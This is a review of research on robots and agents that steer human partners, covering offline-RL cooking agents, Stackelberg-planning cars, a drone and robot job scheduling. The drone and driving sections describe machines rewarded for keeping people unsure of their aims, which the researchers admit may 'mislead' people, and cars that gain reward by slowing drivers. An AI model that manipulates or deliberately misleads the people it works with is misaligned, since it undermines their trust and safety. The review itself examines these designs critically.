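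For the first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the ordinary rules. They recorded another 5 in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters. The other player didn't know about this reward and couldn't predict their partner's moves, so the two coordinated badly. The researchers wanted these games because they show people responding to unusual moves.

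Before training the agent, the researchers rescored every recorded step using the reward they wanted the agent to pursue. If a player put a tomato on the counter to earn the small bonus, that step now scores nothing, but the recording still shows what their partner did next. The researchers can therefore reuse the same games to train the agent for a goal that none of the recorded players had.

### Why an agent overrates what it has never seen

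In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out during training. Hong and colleagues' agent learns a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each situation *s* and action *a*, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 1 percent, so 20 points that arrive 100 steps from now count as about 7. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest *Q*.

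To learn these values, the agent goes through the recorded steps and moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) closer to

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward that followed, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is the action the agent would choose there, and γ is 0.99.

No recorded player may ever have taken *a*′ in that situation, in which case the neural network's value for it is a guess. Some guesses are too high and others too low, and an agent that picks the highest value tends to pick one that is too high. The error then carries back into the values of the steps that led there. An agent that could play the game would try the action, earn less than it expected and correct the value, but an agent with only recordings can't test the action.

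Hong and colleagues used an existing remedy called conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

average of [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − (*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′))]² + λ × average of [log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The averages run over all recorded steps, and the sum runs over the six actions *b* the player could have taken. The first part is the ordinary learning rule. In the second part, the logarithm of the sum is always slightly above the highest of the six values, so the penalty is roughly the gap in value between the action that looks best and the one the recorded player took. The designers choose λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

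Suppose there are only two actions, a recorded one with a value of 10 and an untried one with a value of 13. The penalty is log(e¹⁰ + e¹³) − 10, or about 3.05. It lowers the untried action's value and raises the recorded one's, each with a strength of 0.95λ. If the untried action had a value of 8 instead, the penalty would be only 0.13 and the strength 0.12λ. The correction is therefore much stronger when an untried action looks best.

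Because of this caution, the agent almost always does something that a recorded player did in a similar situation, so any new way of steering has to be a new sequence of familiar moves.

### The plate on the counter

Researchers call joining such moves "stitching". Suppose a soup is ready and the team earns more if the person delivers it. In one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter near their partner, and nothing comes of it. In another, a plate is lying near a player, who picks it up, plates the soup and delivers it 15 steps later. Nobody in either recording uses a plate to get their partner to deliver the soup.

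The agent learns from the second recording that having a plate near the partner while a soup is ready is worth 20 × 0.99¹⁵, or about 17 points, even without the bonus. A player in the first recording creates that situation. If this takes 5 steps, the agent can value the first step at 20 × 0.99²⁰, or about 16 points, although that player earned nothing. If only half of the recorded players in that situation picked up the plate, and the others' games led to no reward, the value would be about 8 points.

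An agent that imitates people can't do this, because it would put plates down only as often as the recorded players did, which was rarely and by accident. Imitating only the best games might remove even those useful accidents.

The trained agent learned to put a plate near the person and then leave to fetch ingredients for the next soup. In the game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the person was carrying an onion, but put it down and plated the soup instead. The researchers found no one using this tactic in the recordings, but they did find its parts, including players putting down plates they had picked up by mistake.

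Stitching works only if the two recordings pass through situations that look the same to the agent. With so few games, an exact match of every tile and object would be rare, so the researchers described each moment with 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the agent's position relative to the other player, the pot and the nearest onion, tomato and plate. Two moments that differ only in a far corner of the kitchen can then look alike. This makes learning from a small set of recordings much easier, but it also means the agent did not learn for itself what matters in a kitchen.

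Hong and colleagues treat the person's policy as fixed in this experiment. The agent changes what is near the person, and the person responds to a nearby plate as they always would. This steering is also gentle, since the person can leave the plate where it is.

### Blocking the onions, but only for a while

In the second experiment, tomato soups earned double and the agent could stand between the person and the onions. Blocking helps only while the person is heading for the onions. Once they turn towards the tomatoes, the agent should go back to cooking. The agent often can't work out where the person is heading from a single snapshot, because someone halfway between the two could be going either way, but it usually can from their last few steps.

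The agent therefore estimates the person's hidden strategy, *z*, throughout the game. One neural network, the encoder, reads the last four situations and summarises them in eight numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict which of the six actions the person will take next. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average of log *P*(person's action | *z*) − average of KL(new estimate of *z* ‖ previous estimate of *z*).

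The first term increases as the predictions improve. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the second term penalises sudden jumps in the estimate. With this penalty, one stray step towards the tomatoes shouldn't make the agent infer that the person has given up on onions. LILI has a similar encoder but doesn't include this penalty.

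The agent then learns as before, except that its values now also depend on *z*, so *Q*(*s*, *a*) becomes *Q*(*s*, *a*, *z*). Standing in front of the onions can have a high value when the person seems to want one and a low value when they don't. Suppose blocking the way for ten steps loses the team 5 points of cooking, and keeping one soup free of onions gains it 20. Blocking is then worthwhile if it has more than a 25 percent chance of redirecting the person. If the person is already walking towards the tomatoes, blocking loses the team 5 points and gains it nothing.

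Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games for each of these two kitchens. They told one player about the tomato bonus and told the other only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try various ways of steering, so the recordings probably contain the tactics the agent later used. The researchers say they wanted this experiment to show only that the agent could adjust its influence as the person changed, not that it could come up with new tactics. They leave open whether one agent could do both.

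Telling the recorded partners that they were missing something may also have made them easier to steer, because it gave them a reason to read a blocked path as a hint. Someone who thinks they know all the rules might just wait for the agent to move.

### Scores with ten players

Ten people tested the agents in both experiments. They played 30 games of 400 steps with each method in each kitchen, an average of three per person. Hong and colleagues plot the average scores as bars without listing the totals, so how the methods rank is clearer than how much they differ.

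In the first experiment, the researchers compared offline reinforcement learning with two imitators, one that copied all the recorded games and one that copied only the ten with the highest rewards. Offline reinforcement learning scored higher than both in every kitchen, and its lead was larger under the changed rules. The ordinary rules are a fairer test, because an imitator of people playing for one reward can hardly be expected to do well when the reward changes. Hong and colleagues say offline reinforcement learning did better because imitators can't outperform the people they copy, who often divided the work badly.

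The second experiment compared five methods. "Latent" is the researchers' word for the version that estimates the hidden strategy.

| Method | What it knows about the partner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Current situation only | Far below both memory and latent |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Current situation only | Far below both memory and latent |
| Offline LILI | A strategy code, updated every few steps | Far below latent |
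| Memory offline reinforcement learning | The last few situations, unprocessed | Second to latent |
| Latent offline reinforcement learning | A strategy code learned from the same situations | Highest |

The comparison with LILI is weak evidence of how well the original LILI works, because Hong and colleagues changed it. LILI was designed to gather new experience as it learned, and they had to remove that part to make it learn from recordings. They also had it update its estimate during a game, which it was not designed to do.

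The gap between memory and latent is more interesting, because both had the same information. Hong and colleagues were surprised by it and suggest that neural networks learn better when one network models the person and another learns how to influence that person. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) explains in more detail when memory causes trouble. Stitching depends on two recordings passing through the same situation. If the agent treats everything it has seen so far as part of the situation, two recordings will almost never match. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the amount of data an agent needs grows in proportion to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with their length.

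For example, if a partner could be in any of ten places at each of four steps, there are 10,000 possible histories. If all that matters is whether they are heading for onions or tomatoes, there are only two cases to learn. The paper also proves that an agent needs far less data if it first learns a compact summary containing only what matters for choosing an action. The eight-number code is a summary of this kind, although it was trained to predict the person's actions, not to pick out what matters for the agent's own. The agent had very little data to learn from in the second experiment, where training used each of the 24,000 recorded steps for a kitchen about 210 times on average.

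### Did the people change?

Higher scores alone don't show that the people changed. A team can also score higher because the agent cooks better or better anticipates what its partner will do next. An agent that only anticipated people's changes of plan would be adapting well without steering anyone.

Xie and colleagues separated prediction from steering in air hockey by training a version of LILI that could only predict. A similar cooking agent that estimates the hidden strategy but never plans to change it would show how much of the gain in *Overcooked* comes from steering.

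Practice could also have affected the scores. The second experiment had 300 games, with 30 for each of five methods in each of two kitchens. That is 30 games per person, and the same ten people had already taken part in the first experiment. Someone who keeps finding an agent in front of the onions may work out that tomatoes are worth more, and then remember it when playing with a different agent. This would make the differences between agents look smaller than they are if players met them in a mixed order, but would make the steering agent look better if players met it last.

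The clearest signs that people changed their behaviour come from two games that Hong and colleagues illustrate. In one, the person put down an onion to plate the soup. In the other, the agent blocked the way to the onions until the person seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. But two chosen games can't show how often people changed their behaviour. Counting how often they fetched tomatoes after the agent had blocked the onions, or used a plate it had left for them, would measure this more directly. Such counts are feasible in *Overcooked*, since Biswas and colleagues counted how often one partner set up the other's next move.

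Hong and colleagues report no ratings of the agents by the people who played with them. A person might welcome a plate that appears beside them at the right moment and be irritated when the agent stands in their way, but the scores don't measure either reaction, or whether people realised the agent did these things on purpose.

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, people played this game with an agent that had practised with simulated partners, whose hidden preferences were meant to represent human biases. Teams of this agent and a real person scored higher than teams with the baseline agents, and people rated it the most assistive. But it was built to cope with people's preferences, so its ratings are a poor guide to how people would feel about an agent that tries to override those preferences. It also needed a simulator for practice, which Hong and colleagues were trying to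 do without.

### Learning to steer before meeting the partner

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* groups the cooking agent with a later robot called SLIDE as examples of influence learned through offline reinforcement learning, but the two are offline in different senses. SLIDE is offline because it stops learning before it is used. It trains in a simulator, where it can try out any number of actions, whereas the cooking agent learns from a fixed set of recordings.

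Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, designed SLIDE to address collisions, a problem that the cooking game doesn't have. A robot arm and a simulated human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on the same table. The simulated person wants a different kind of object from the robot's, so the robot can reach for a bottle to get the person to take a mug and move out of its way. But if the robot counts on this and the person doesn't move, the arms collide.

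SLIDE trains the robot against an imaginary opponent that tries to cause a collision, but limits the opponent to moves that are reasonably likely according to a prediction model, given what the robot is about to do. Training against an unrestricted opponent makes the robot safe but slow, because it prepares for moves that no real person would make. With SLIDE, if the robot's plan will probably make the person reach elsewhere, the opponent has fewer ways to cause a collision, and the robot can act less cautiously.

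Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials with each type of robot:

| Robot | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Prepares for any possible move | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the person but ignores its own effect on them | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The robots in the third and fourth rows differ only in whether the prediction takes the robot's own plan into account, so comparing them isolates the effect of steering. Steering saved 0.6 seconds per trial and added about four collisions per thousand. Whether the time saved justifies the extra collisions depends on how hard the arms hit each other.

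SLIDE also coped with a simulated person who never changed goals, colliding in 1.8 percent of those trials and taking 2.0 seconds on average. In one example, it tried to get this person to switch, gave up after a few steps and took another object, much as the table-carrying robot gives way to someone who keeps pushing. It collided more often, in 3.8 percent of trials, with a simulated person who always went for the robot's apparent goal. All of these people were programs, and the influenceable one switched goals because the researchers had programmed it to. Hong and colleagues' evidence is stronger in this respect because their agent had to influence real people.

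Designers of an agent that learns from recordings also need a way to tell whether it is any good before people have to work with it. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data to estimate how well a policy would perform, then uses those estimates to choose how the agent describes each situation and which reward it learns from. The paper aims for an agent that adjusts its support to a person juggling several tasks, not one that steers, but the cooking agent's designers had to make the same two choices.

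Singh and colleagues first tried this on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. An agent given the standard description of the situation scored 231 on average. Adding two random numbers to the description reduced the score to 94, and leaving out the spacecraft's position reduced it to −15. The estimates ranked the three versions correctly without the agent playing any games. These results suggest that Hong and colleagues' 64 hand-chosen numbers may have contributed a great deal to their agent's success.

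The estimates were less reliable for comparing agents trained in different ways. Both methods Singh and colleagues tested rated their worst offline agent above one that moved at random, although the offline agent scored lower (−211 compared with −154). A new steering tactic is probably even harder to evaluate. If nobody in the recordings used the tactic, the estimate has to combine pieces of different games, as the agent does, and can be wrong in the same ways about how people will respond.

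Designers can also use this approach for goals other than the team's score. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues apply it to software that helps people make decisions in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward can be the accuracy of the joint decision, how much the person's own skill improves, or how much they enjoy the task. A cooking agent rewarded for improving the person's skill might have less reason to block the onions in every game and more reason to help the person discover that tomatoes are worth more. But to train it, researchers would need recordings that show what people had learned, and a record of moves and deliveries doesn't show that.

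Hong and colleagues named conversation as a more realistic setting for testing their findings. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) took up that problem with language models in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. They point out that developers mostly train these models to give a single good answer, but in many real conversations an agent's words also draw out information or change the other person's opinion.

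## The drone and the car whose influence wore off

People played only a few games with each of the cooking agents. An agent that stands in front of the onions may redirect someone in the first game, but by the thirtieth that person may have learned to wait or walk around it. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested for this loss of influence with an autonomous car that tries to slow down human drivers. The car used a planning method that *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) had shown to work in the short term.

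### A car that plans for the driver's reply

Autonomous cars traditionally predict where other drivers will go and keep out of their way, which makes them overly cautious. Sadigh and colleagues pointed out that where other drivers go depends partly on what the autonomous car does, so the car can choose movements to get a particular reaction.

Their method treats the encounter as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then picks the reply that is best for the follower. The car is the leader. It works out

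driver's reply to a plan = the driving that earns the driver the most, given that plan,

car's plan = the plan that earns the car the most, given the driver's reply to it.

The following merging example uses the scoring rules from Sagheb and colleagues' experiments. At each moment, the driver earns points equal to their speed and loses 100 for a collision. The car loses points equal to the driver's speed, and 10 for a collision. Suppose the driver is in the left lane at a speed of 10, and the car is slightly ahead in the right lane.

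| Car's plan | Driver's points for keeping speed | Driver's points for braking to 4 | Driver's best reply | Car's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 10 | 4 | Keep speed | −10 |
| Merge in front | −90 | 4 | Brake | −4 |

The car merges because it predicts that the driver will brake. It gains 6 points and the driver loses 6.

A real car has no direct access to a driver's preferences, so they have to be estimated. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes how the researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and worked out which reward best explained their driving. She also explains that the car plans as a leader because solving the full game, in which each side reasons about the other, takes too long, and because people don't solve games in their heads while driving. The simpler model assumes that the driver can foresee the car's next few moves and respond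 to them.

In a test with 10 drivers, the car slowed people down by merging in front of them. It also got them to move left or right by blocking two lanes, and to go first at an intersection by backing up slightly. The drivers didn't react exactly as the model predicted, but they changed their driving in the intended direction. Sadigh warned that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios". In a later version, the car nudged towards a driver's lane to find out whether they were paying attention, but its model still treated the driver's priorities as unaffected by the car's behaviour.

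The method is still in use. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, includes it among the ways to plan the actions of a car that interacts with human drivers.

### Drivers stop yielding within 12 encounters

Sagheb and colleagues had each person meet the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Another 10 people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone could see their own score.

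Online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first on the highway and at the intersection, but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded to begin with. People in the simulator got significantly further along the road by the last encounter in all three settings. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that people learned to disregard or avoid the car within 12 encounters. That count is for each setting, so someone might have met the car up to 35 times before their twelfth encounter at the intersection, for example.

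People might also have improved because they got better at driving in the simulator. To limit this, the researchers had them practise without the other car until they reached expert-level scores. The online results are more convincing on this point because choosing "pass" from a menu takes no driving skill. But neither group had a comparison car that wasn't trying to slow them down, so some of the change may come from getting used to sharing the road with any car.

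The model already assumes that drivers can foresee what the car will do. Drivers who are familiar with the car can also act before it does, which would explain why its influence weakened. In the example above, a driver who knows that a merge is coming could speed up until the two cars are side by side. Merging would then cause a collision and earn the car −20, while staying in its lane would earn −10, so the car would stay and the driver would become the leader.

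Two cars can also have problems when their plans are incompatible. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) showed in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* that methods based on Stackelberg games are prone to a problem they call conflict, which leads to inefficient and potentially dangerous driving.

### A driver whose reactions change

The planner that Sagheb and colleagues tested against a RILI-type method in 2025 uses a model of the person with two hidden quantities. The first, *z*, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule by which they change strategy, for example "slow down if the car merges". Both depend on what the car does:

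next *z* depends on the situation, both drivers' actions, *z* and φ;

next φ depends on the situation, both drivers' actions and φ.

LILI and RILI lack the second line, and the Stackelberg car leaves out φ altogether. The new planner keeps a range of possible values for *z* and φ, as the table-carrying robot did for adaptability, and updates them as it watches the person.

To test the planner, the researchers simulated a driver who starts as a follower but becomes a leader, acting first, if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver goes back to following. A car that merges every time will slow this driver four times before the driver becomes a leader. A car that merges in no more than three of any six consecutive encounters can keep slowing the driver half the time indefinitely. The planner can therefore do better by sometimes holding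 back, a benefit that is missed when each encounter is treated as a separate game.

Over 100 simulated encounters, the new planner held drivers back significantly more than the Stackelberg car did and had fewer collisions. The lower number of collisions matters because, under the driver's rule, a crash helps the car by turning an assertive driver back into a follower. With a penalty of only 10 for a collision, a planner might conceivably have learned to exploit this rule by crashing.

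This approach requires a lot of computation because the car has to consider how each possible action would change the situation, the person's strategy, the person's rule, and its own estimates of that strategy and rule. Sagheb and colleagues say that this becomes impractical as the task gets more complicated or involves more people, so designers will often need a shortcut.

### A bonus for keeping people unsure

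The shortcut that the researchers tested takes φ to be what the person believes about the robot's aims. At each step, the robot maximises

task reward + λ × *H*(φ at the next step),

where *H* is the entropy of the person's belief, and the designers choose λ, which sets how much the person's uncertainty is worth.

Suppose the person is unsure whether the robot cares about avoiding collisions. If they think both possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. If they are 90 percent sure of one, it is about 0.47 bits. With λ at 10, the robot will therefore give up as much as about 5.3 points on its task to keep the person evenly divided rather than let them become 90 percent sure.

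The robot predicts what the person will believe by assuming that they treat its actions as evidence. If it backs away from someone at a distance, they will become more confident that it wants to avoid them. If they are already confident of this, the robot can restore some doubt by coming closer next time.

Designers usually try to make a robot's intentions easy to read. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that they propose the opposite, and that such robots may "mislead" people. In 2022 they also considered two other ways to make the robot unpredictable, adding random noise to its movements and rewarding it for taking varied paths. They compared these methods on five kinds of simulated driver, two of which imitated real participants from early and late in the first experiment. Rewarding the robot for uncertainty about its aims held back every kind of driver more than adding noise or using the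 original method did.

Mun and colleagues criticise this approach as unrealistic because it still relies on a leader and a follower who always gives the best reply.

### Eleven people and a drone

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the shortcut with a real drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks and build a tower, while the drone flew across their path. If neither gave way, they would collide, so the drone reversed when the person got too close. Each person crossed paths with two versions of the drone, 25 times each, and about half started with each version.

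The ordinary Stackelberg drone always gave way at the same distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between an aggressive mode, giving way only when the person was very close, and a defensive mode, giving way from further off. It spent significantly less time reversing than the ordinary drone. The 2022 and 2025 papers both report this experiment, under different names for the method, so it counts as one piece of evidence.

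This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers used time spent reversing to measure how much the drone influenced people, but the drone reverses less in aggressive mode by design, whatever the person does. It should reverse more in defensive mode, but the two effects may not cancel out. Testing a third drone that always gave way late would have shown whether unpredictability helped or whether being more aggressive was enough. The statistical test also treats hundreds of crossings as independent, although they came from 11 people.

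The experiment doesn't clearly show that the ordinary drone lost its influence, either. The drone spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The researchers noticed that people insisted on going first more often as they got to know the drone, perhaps because they had learned when it would back off.

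### Twenty drivers and 180 trials each

For the last experiment, Sagheb and colleagues returned to the driving simulator with 20 people and the full planner. Each person met each of three versions of the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for 180 trials in total. The first version was the original Stackelberg car. The second used the same plans with random noise added to its movements, and the third used the new model of a driver whose reactions change.

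| Measure | How the full planner compared with the other two cars |
|---|---|
| Driver's progress along the road | Significantly less, in both settings |
| Car's own reward | Significantly higher, in both settings |
| Collisions at the intersection | Significantly fewer |
| Collisions on the highway | About the same as the noisy car |
| "The car was predictable" | Significantly lower ratings |
| "I changed my inputs because of the car" | Significantly higher ratings |

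All three cars could slow people down or cross in front of them at first. In the researchers' illustrated examples, drivers later found ways around the Stackelberg car and the noisy one, but the car with the full planner was still crossing the intersection ahead of the driver at the end of its 30 trials. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that the full planner didn't reduce collisions on the highway as it did at the intersection because highway drivers could keep weaving between lanes to try to pass. People have clearer expectations about who goes first at an intersection.

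The full planner had no bonus for keeping people uncertain, but people still found it hard to predict, presumably because it changed its behaviour as its estimate of each driver changed. They found the noisy car easier to predict, even though its movements varied at random. They could probably still tell what it was trying to do.

These results are better evidence for modeling how the driver changes than for being deliberately unpredictable. The full planner differs from the other cars in several ways, and any of them could explain its success. It may have saved its merges for moments when they would work, as in the simulation, and its unpredictability may have been only a side effect. Testing a planner that used the same model but signaled its moves in advance would help separate the effect of the model from that of unpredictability, but the experiment didn't include one.

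The researchers asked about predictability and about having to change one's driving, but they report no ratings of trust, comfort or fairness. In a later study by Mun and colleagues, the unpredictable merging car had the lowest median ratings for both trust and comfort, which suggests that drivers in the earlier study may have disliked the experience.

### Whose reward went up

In most of the earlier cases, the person and the robot at least nominally wanted the same result. Sagheb and colleagues define influence without requiring this. Under their definition, a robot influences a person if it changes the person's behavior and its own expected reward rises as a result. The person's reward can rise, fall or stay the same.

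In the driving experiments, the driver earned points for speed and the car lost the same number, so apart from the penalties, the car could gain points only if the driver lost them. The experimenters judged the car's success by how much it reduced the driver's progress along the road, which directly measured the points the driver had lost. When the car's influence "wore off", drivers were getting better at the task the experimenters had given them.

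Adding the two rewards together gives a rough measure of joint performance. The speeds cancel out, leaving a loss of 110 points for a collision and a penalty if the driver leaves the road. Slowing someone down therefore does not improve the total, but having fewer collisions at the intersection is an improvement for both. The reduction in collisions is the study's best argument that a teammate could benefit from the full planner, although the researchers present it as only one of several results.

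Sagheb and colleagues describe slowing people down as a safety measure, for example to keep them below the speed limit. That could be a good reason, but the car's reward contains no speed limit. The reward keeps rising as the driver slows down, so it is higher when the driver stops than when they drive at a safe speed, and higher still when they reverse. A reward that penalised only speeding would fit the stated purpose much better.

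The drone experiment is less one-sided. The person and the drone were each meant to cross quickly, and one had to wait. Letting the drone go first might be best for the pair if the person loses only a moment. To test this, the researchers would have needed to report how long people took to build their towers as well as how long the drone spent reversing. An unpredictable drone might slow people down even when it gives way, because they may hesitate before they realise it is doing so.

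The planning method doesn't require the car to work against the driver. At the intersection in the 2016 study, the car backed up to let people go first. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a term for courtesy toward other people to the car's reward, and reports that the car then leaves the person more space when it merges. The same term also made predictions of real drivers' paths more accurate, which suggests that people give some weight to each other's convenience.

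### Could a teammate justify being unpredictable?

When partners share a reward, they usually earn less if they can't predict what the other will do. Suppose the robot in the ten-round example chooses between plans A and B by tossing a coin. The person's best option is to choose A every time, which earns the team 10 in about half the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 5 per round. They would get 6 per round if the robot followed the person in choosing B, and 10 if it reliably chose A.

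The case for unpredictability is stronger when the person has learned to wait for the robot to give in, as some people did with HERB in the hallway. If the robot varied how long it insisted on its plan, they couldn't count on it giving in, and some might try the plan. But everyone followed HERB when it could tell them which way to turn, so speaking is a simpler solution for teams that can talk.

It also matters what the person is unsure about. A robot could tell people that it will sometimes insist on its own plan, and why, without saying when. They would know its aims and could decide whether to go along with them. The entropy bonus instead rewards the robot for making people unsure of its aims, and with the drone, this meant doubt about whether it was trying to avoid hitting people. That would be very hard to defend in a team, where people need to know it is safe to work close to the robot.

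By being more predictable, a robot can also discourage people from taking advantage of it. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people play 20 rounds of an online game in which their car and an autonomous one met at a one-lane bridge. Whichever car started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The cautious version of the autonomous car always backed off to avoid a collision, and people soon learned to force their way across. One participant wrote that the car was "completely submissive".

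The other version followed the same right-of-way rules but honked when someone forced it off the bridge. In the next round it honked throughout and blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds, so the person could earn only about 2 cents. If the person then respected the right of way, it went back to normal.

Of the people who forced their way across at least once, all 16 who faced the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the car that retaliated. People didn't seem to resent the retaliation. In the group with the retaliating car, 85 percent called the car's driving fair, not significantly different from the 91 percent for the cautious car. People in the retaliating car's group were also much more likely to call their own driving fair (73 percent compared with 32 percent).

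This car kept some of its influence because people could see the rule and avoid the penalty by following it. Cooper and colleagues say that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was behaving this way, but this is an informal observation, and the experiment didn't test the horn separately. The method would still be a poor fit for most teams, because the car also delays itself while it blocks the bridge, and the 18-second delay would hurt both partners if they share a reward.

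## What people lose track of when the machine takes the lead

A machine that leads a cooperative team can make people pay less attention, whereas drivers who kept meeting the merging car had to watch it closely because it might cut in at any moment. If the machine plans well and tells everyone what to do next, a person no longer needs to follow what the rest of the team is doing. They may then be slow to take over when the machine fails. Over months, they may also get worse at the work itself.

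### A robot that hands out the jobs

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, set up a small Lego factory to test how much of the planning a robot should do. Each of 24 participants worked with a robot and a human assistant, who was played by an experimenter. The team had to make eight parts, and each part took two jobs, fetching and building, for a total of 16. Fetching meant getting a kit, checking its contents and bringing it to a building station. The two people could do both jobs, but the robot could only fetch. Only one team member at a time could use each fetching station, and the team had ten minutes to finish a part once someone had started fetching its kit.

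Every participant did the task three times. In one version, they decided who did each job. In another, they chose only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the last, the robot assigned all the jobs. In all three versions, the robot decided the order of the jobs, and its scheduling program signaled when each person should start the next one.

That program tries to give the busiest team member as little work as possible. It then puts the jobs in order and checks that nobody needs an occupied station or misses a deadline. It repeats this for 25 ways of dividing the work and keeps the best schedule. The participants had to do their part of the planning on paper, using a list of how long each team member took to do each job.

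| Who gave out the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Teams were significantly faster at both planning and assembly when the robot assigned all the jobs. But of the 347 seconds saved compared with having the participant assign them, 285 were planning time. That saving would matter little in a factory that used the same schedule for weeks, where the gain would be closer to the 11 percent saved in assembly. People also planned only once under each arrangement and might have become faster with practice.

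In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, people were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like shared planning best. One participant said that planning for three "was a headache for me". Another objected that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

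This is weaker evidence than it seems that workers want to give up control. The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes in a lab, and their own jobs weren't at risk from robots. They may also have disliked doing arithmetic under time pressure more than they disliked being in charge. Some suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it, which the experiment didn't test.

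The robot also corrected a mistake in how people divided the work. When people chose only their own jobs, they took on about 12 percent more work than the robot would have given them. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long they will take and overestimate how long others will take. In a follow-up experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same program produced the schedule. With this partner, participants gave themselves about 11 percent less work than the program would have. They seem to have been more willing to leave work to a person than to a robot, although both fetched kits at the same speed.

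### Stopping the work to ask questions

Neither experiment tested situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening in the task and what will happen next. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) measured it in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*. They gave 20 new people the Lego task, and each person planned in only one of the three ways. Everyone had three minutes to study the finished schedule before the team started work.

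After about 200 seconds, the experimenter stopped the work without warning and handed out a questionnaire about what each team member was doing, what they had just done, everything they had done so far and what they would do next. The method comes from research on pilots, in which experimenters blank out the displays in a simulated cockpit and ask the pilot what was on them.

For each team member, the score counts

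jobs the participant listed wrongly + jobs the participant left out,

and the team's score is the sum for all three members. Suppose the robot is fetching a kit and the participant thinks the assistant is doing it. That counts as one wrong job for the assistant and one missing job for the robot, so a single mix-up costs two points.

| Who gave out the jobs | Mistakes about current jobs | Mistakes about all past jobs |
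|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

When the robot planned everything, people made the equivalent of about one mix-up over current jobs and four over past ones. They did significantly worse on current jobs than people who had shared the planning, and on past jobs than people who had done all of it. The other differences in the table could be due to chance, and Gombolay and colleagues list no significant differences for the previous job or for future ones. With only about seven people in each group, the study could have missed small or medium effects.

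People's confidence was a poor measure of what they knew. Those who had shared the planning made the fewest mistakes about current jobs but were significantly less confident about those jobs than people who had planned everything. So a designer can't tell whether people are keeping track just by asking them.

People also misjudged how fast the team was. In another experiment in the same paper, the robot gave 18 people schedules that took about the same time but differed in how busy each person was and whether they got the kind of job they preferred. People rated the robot better when it kept them busy and when it gave them jobs they liked. When it did both, they felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as it could, although it was no faster.

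### Why planning keeps people informed

To divide up 16 jobs, a person has to think about who can build, who is quick at fetching and who will need which station, so they know roughly where everyone should be once the work starts. Someone who receives a finished schedule can do their own part well without knowing any of this, because the program signals when to start each job. They stop keeping track of facts that they would need only if they had to assign the jobs themselves.

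Researchers describe people who lose track of a situation when a machine takes the lead as "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task in which a program gave expert advice. When the program failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

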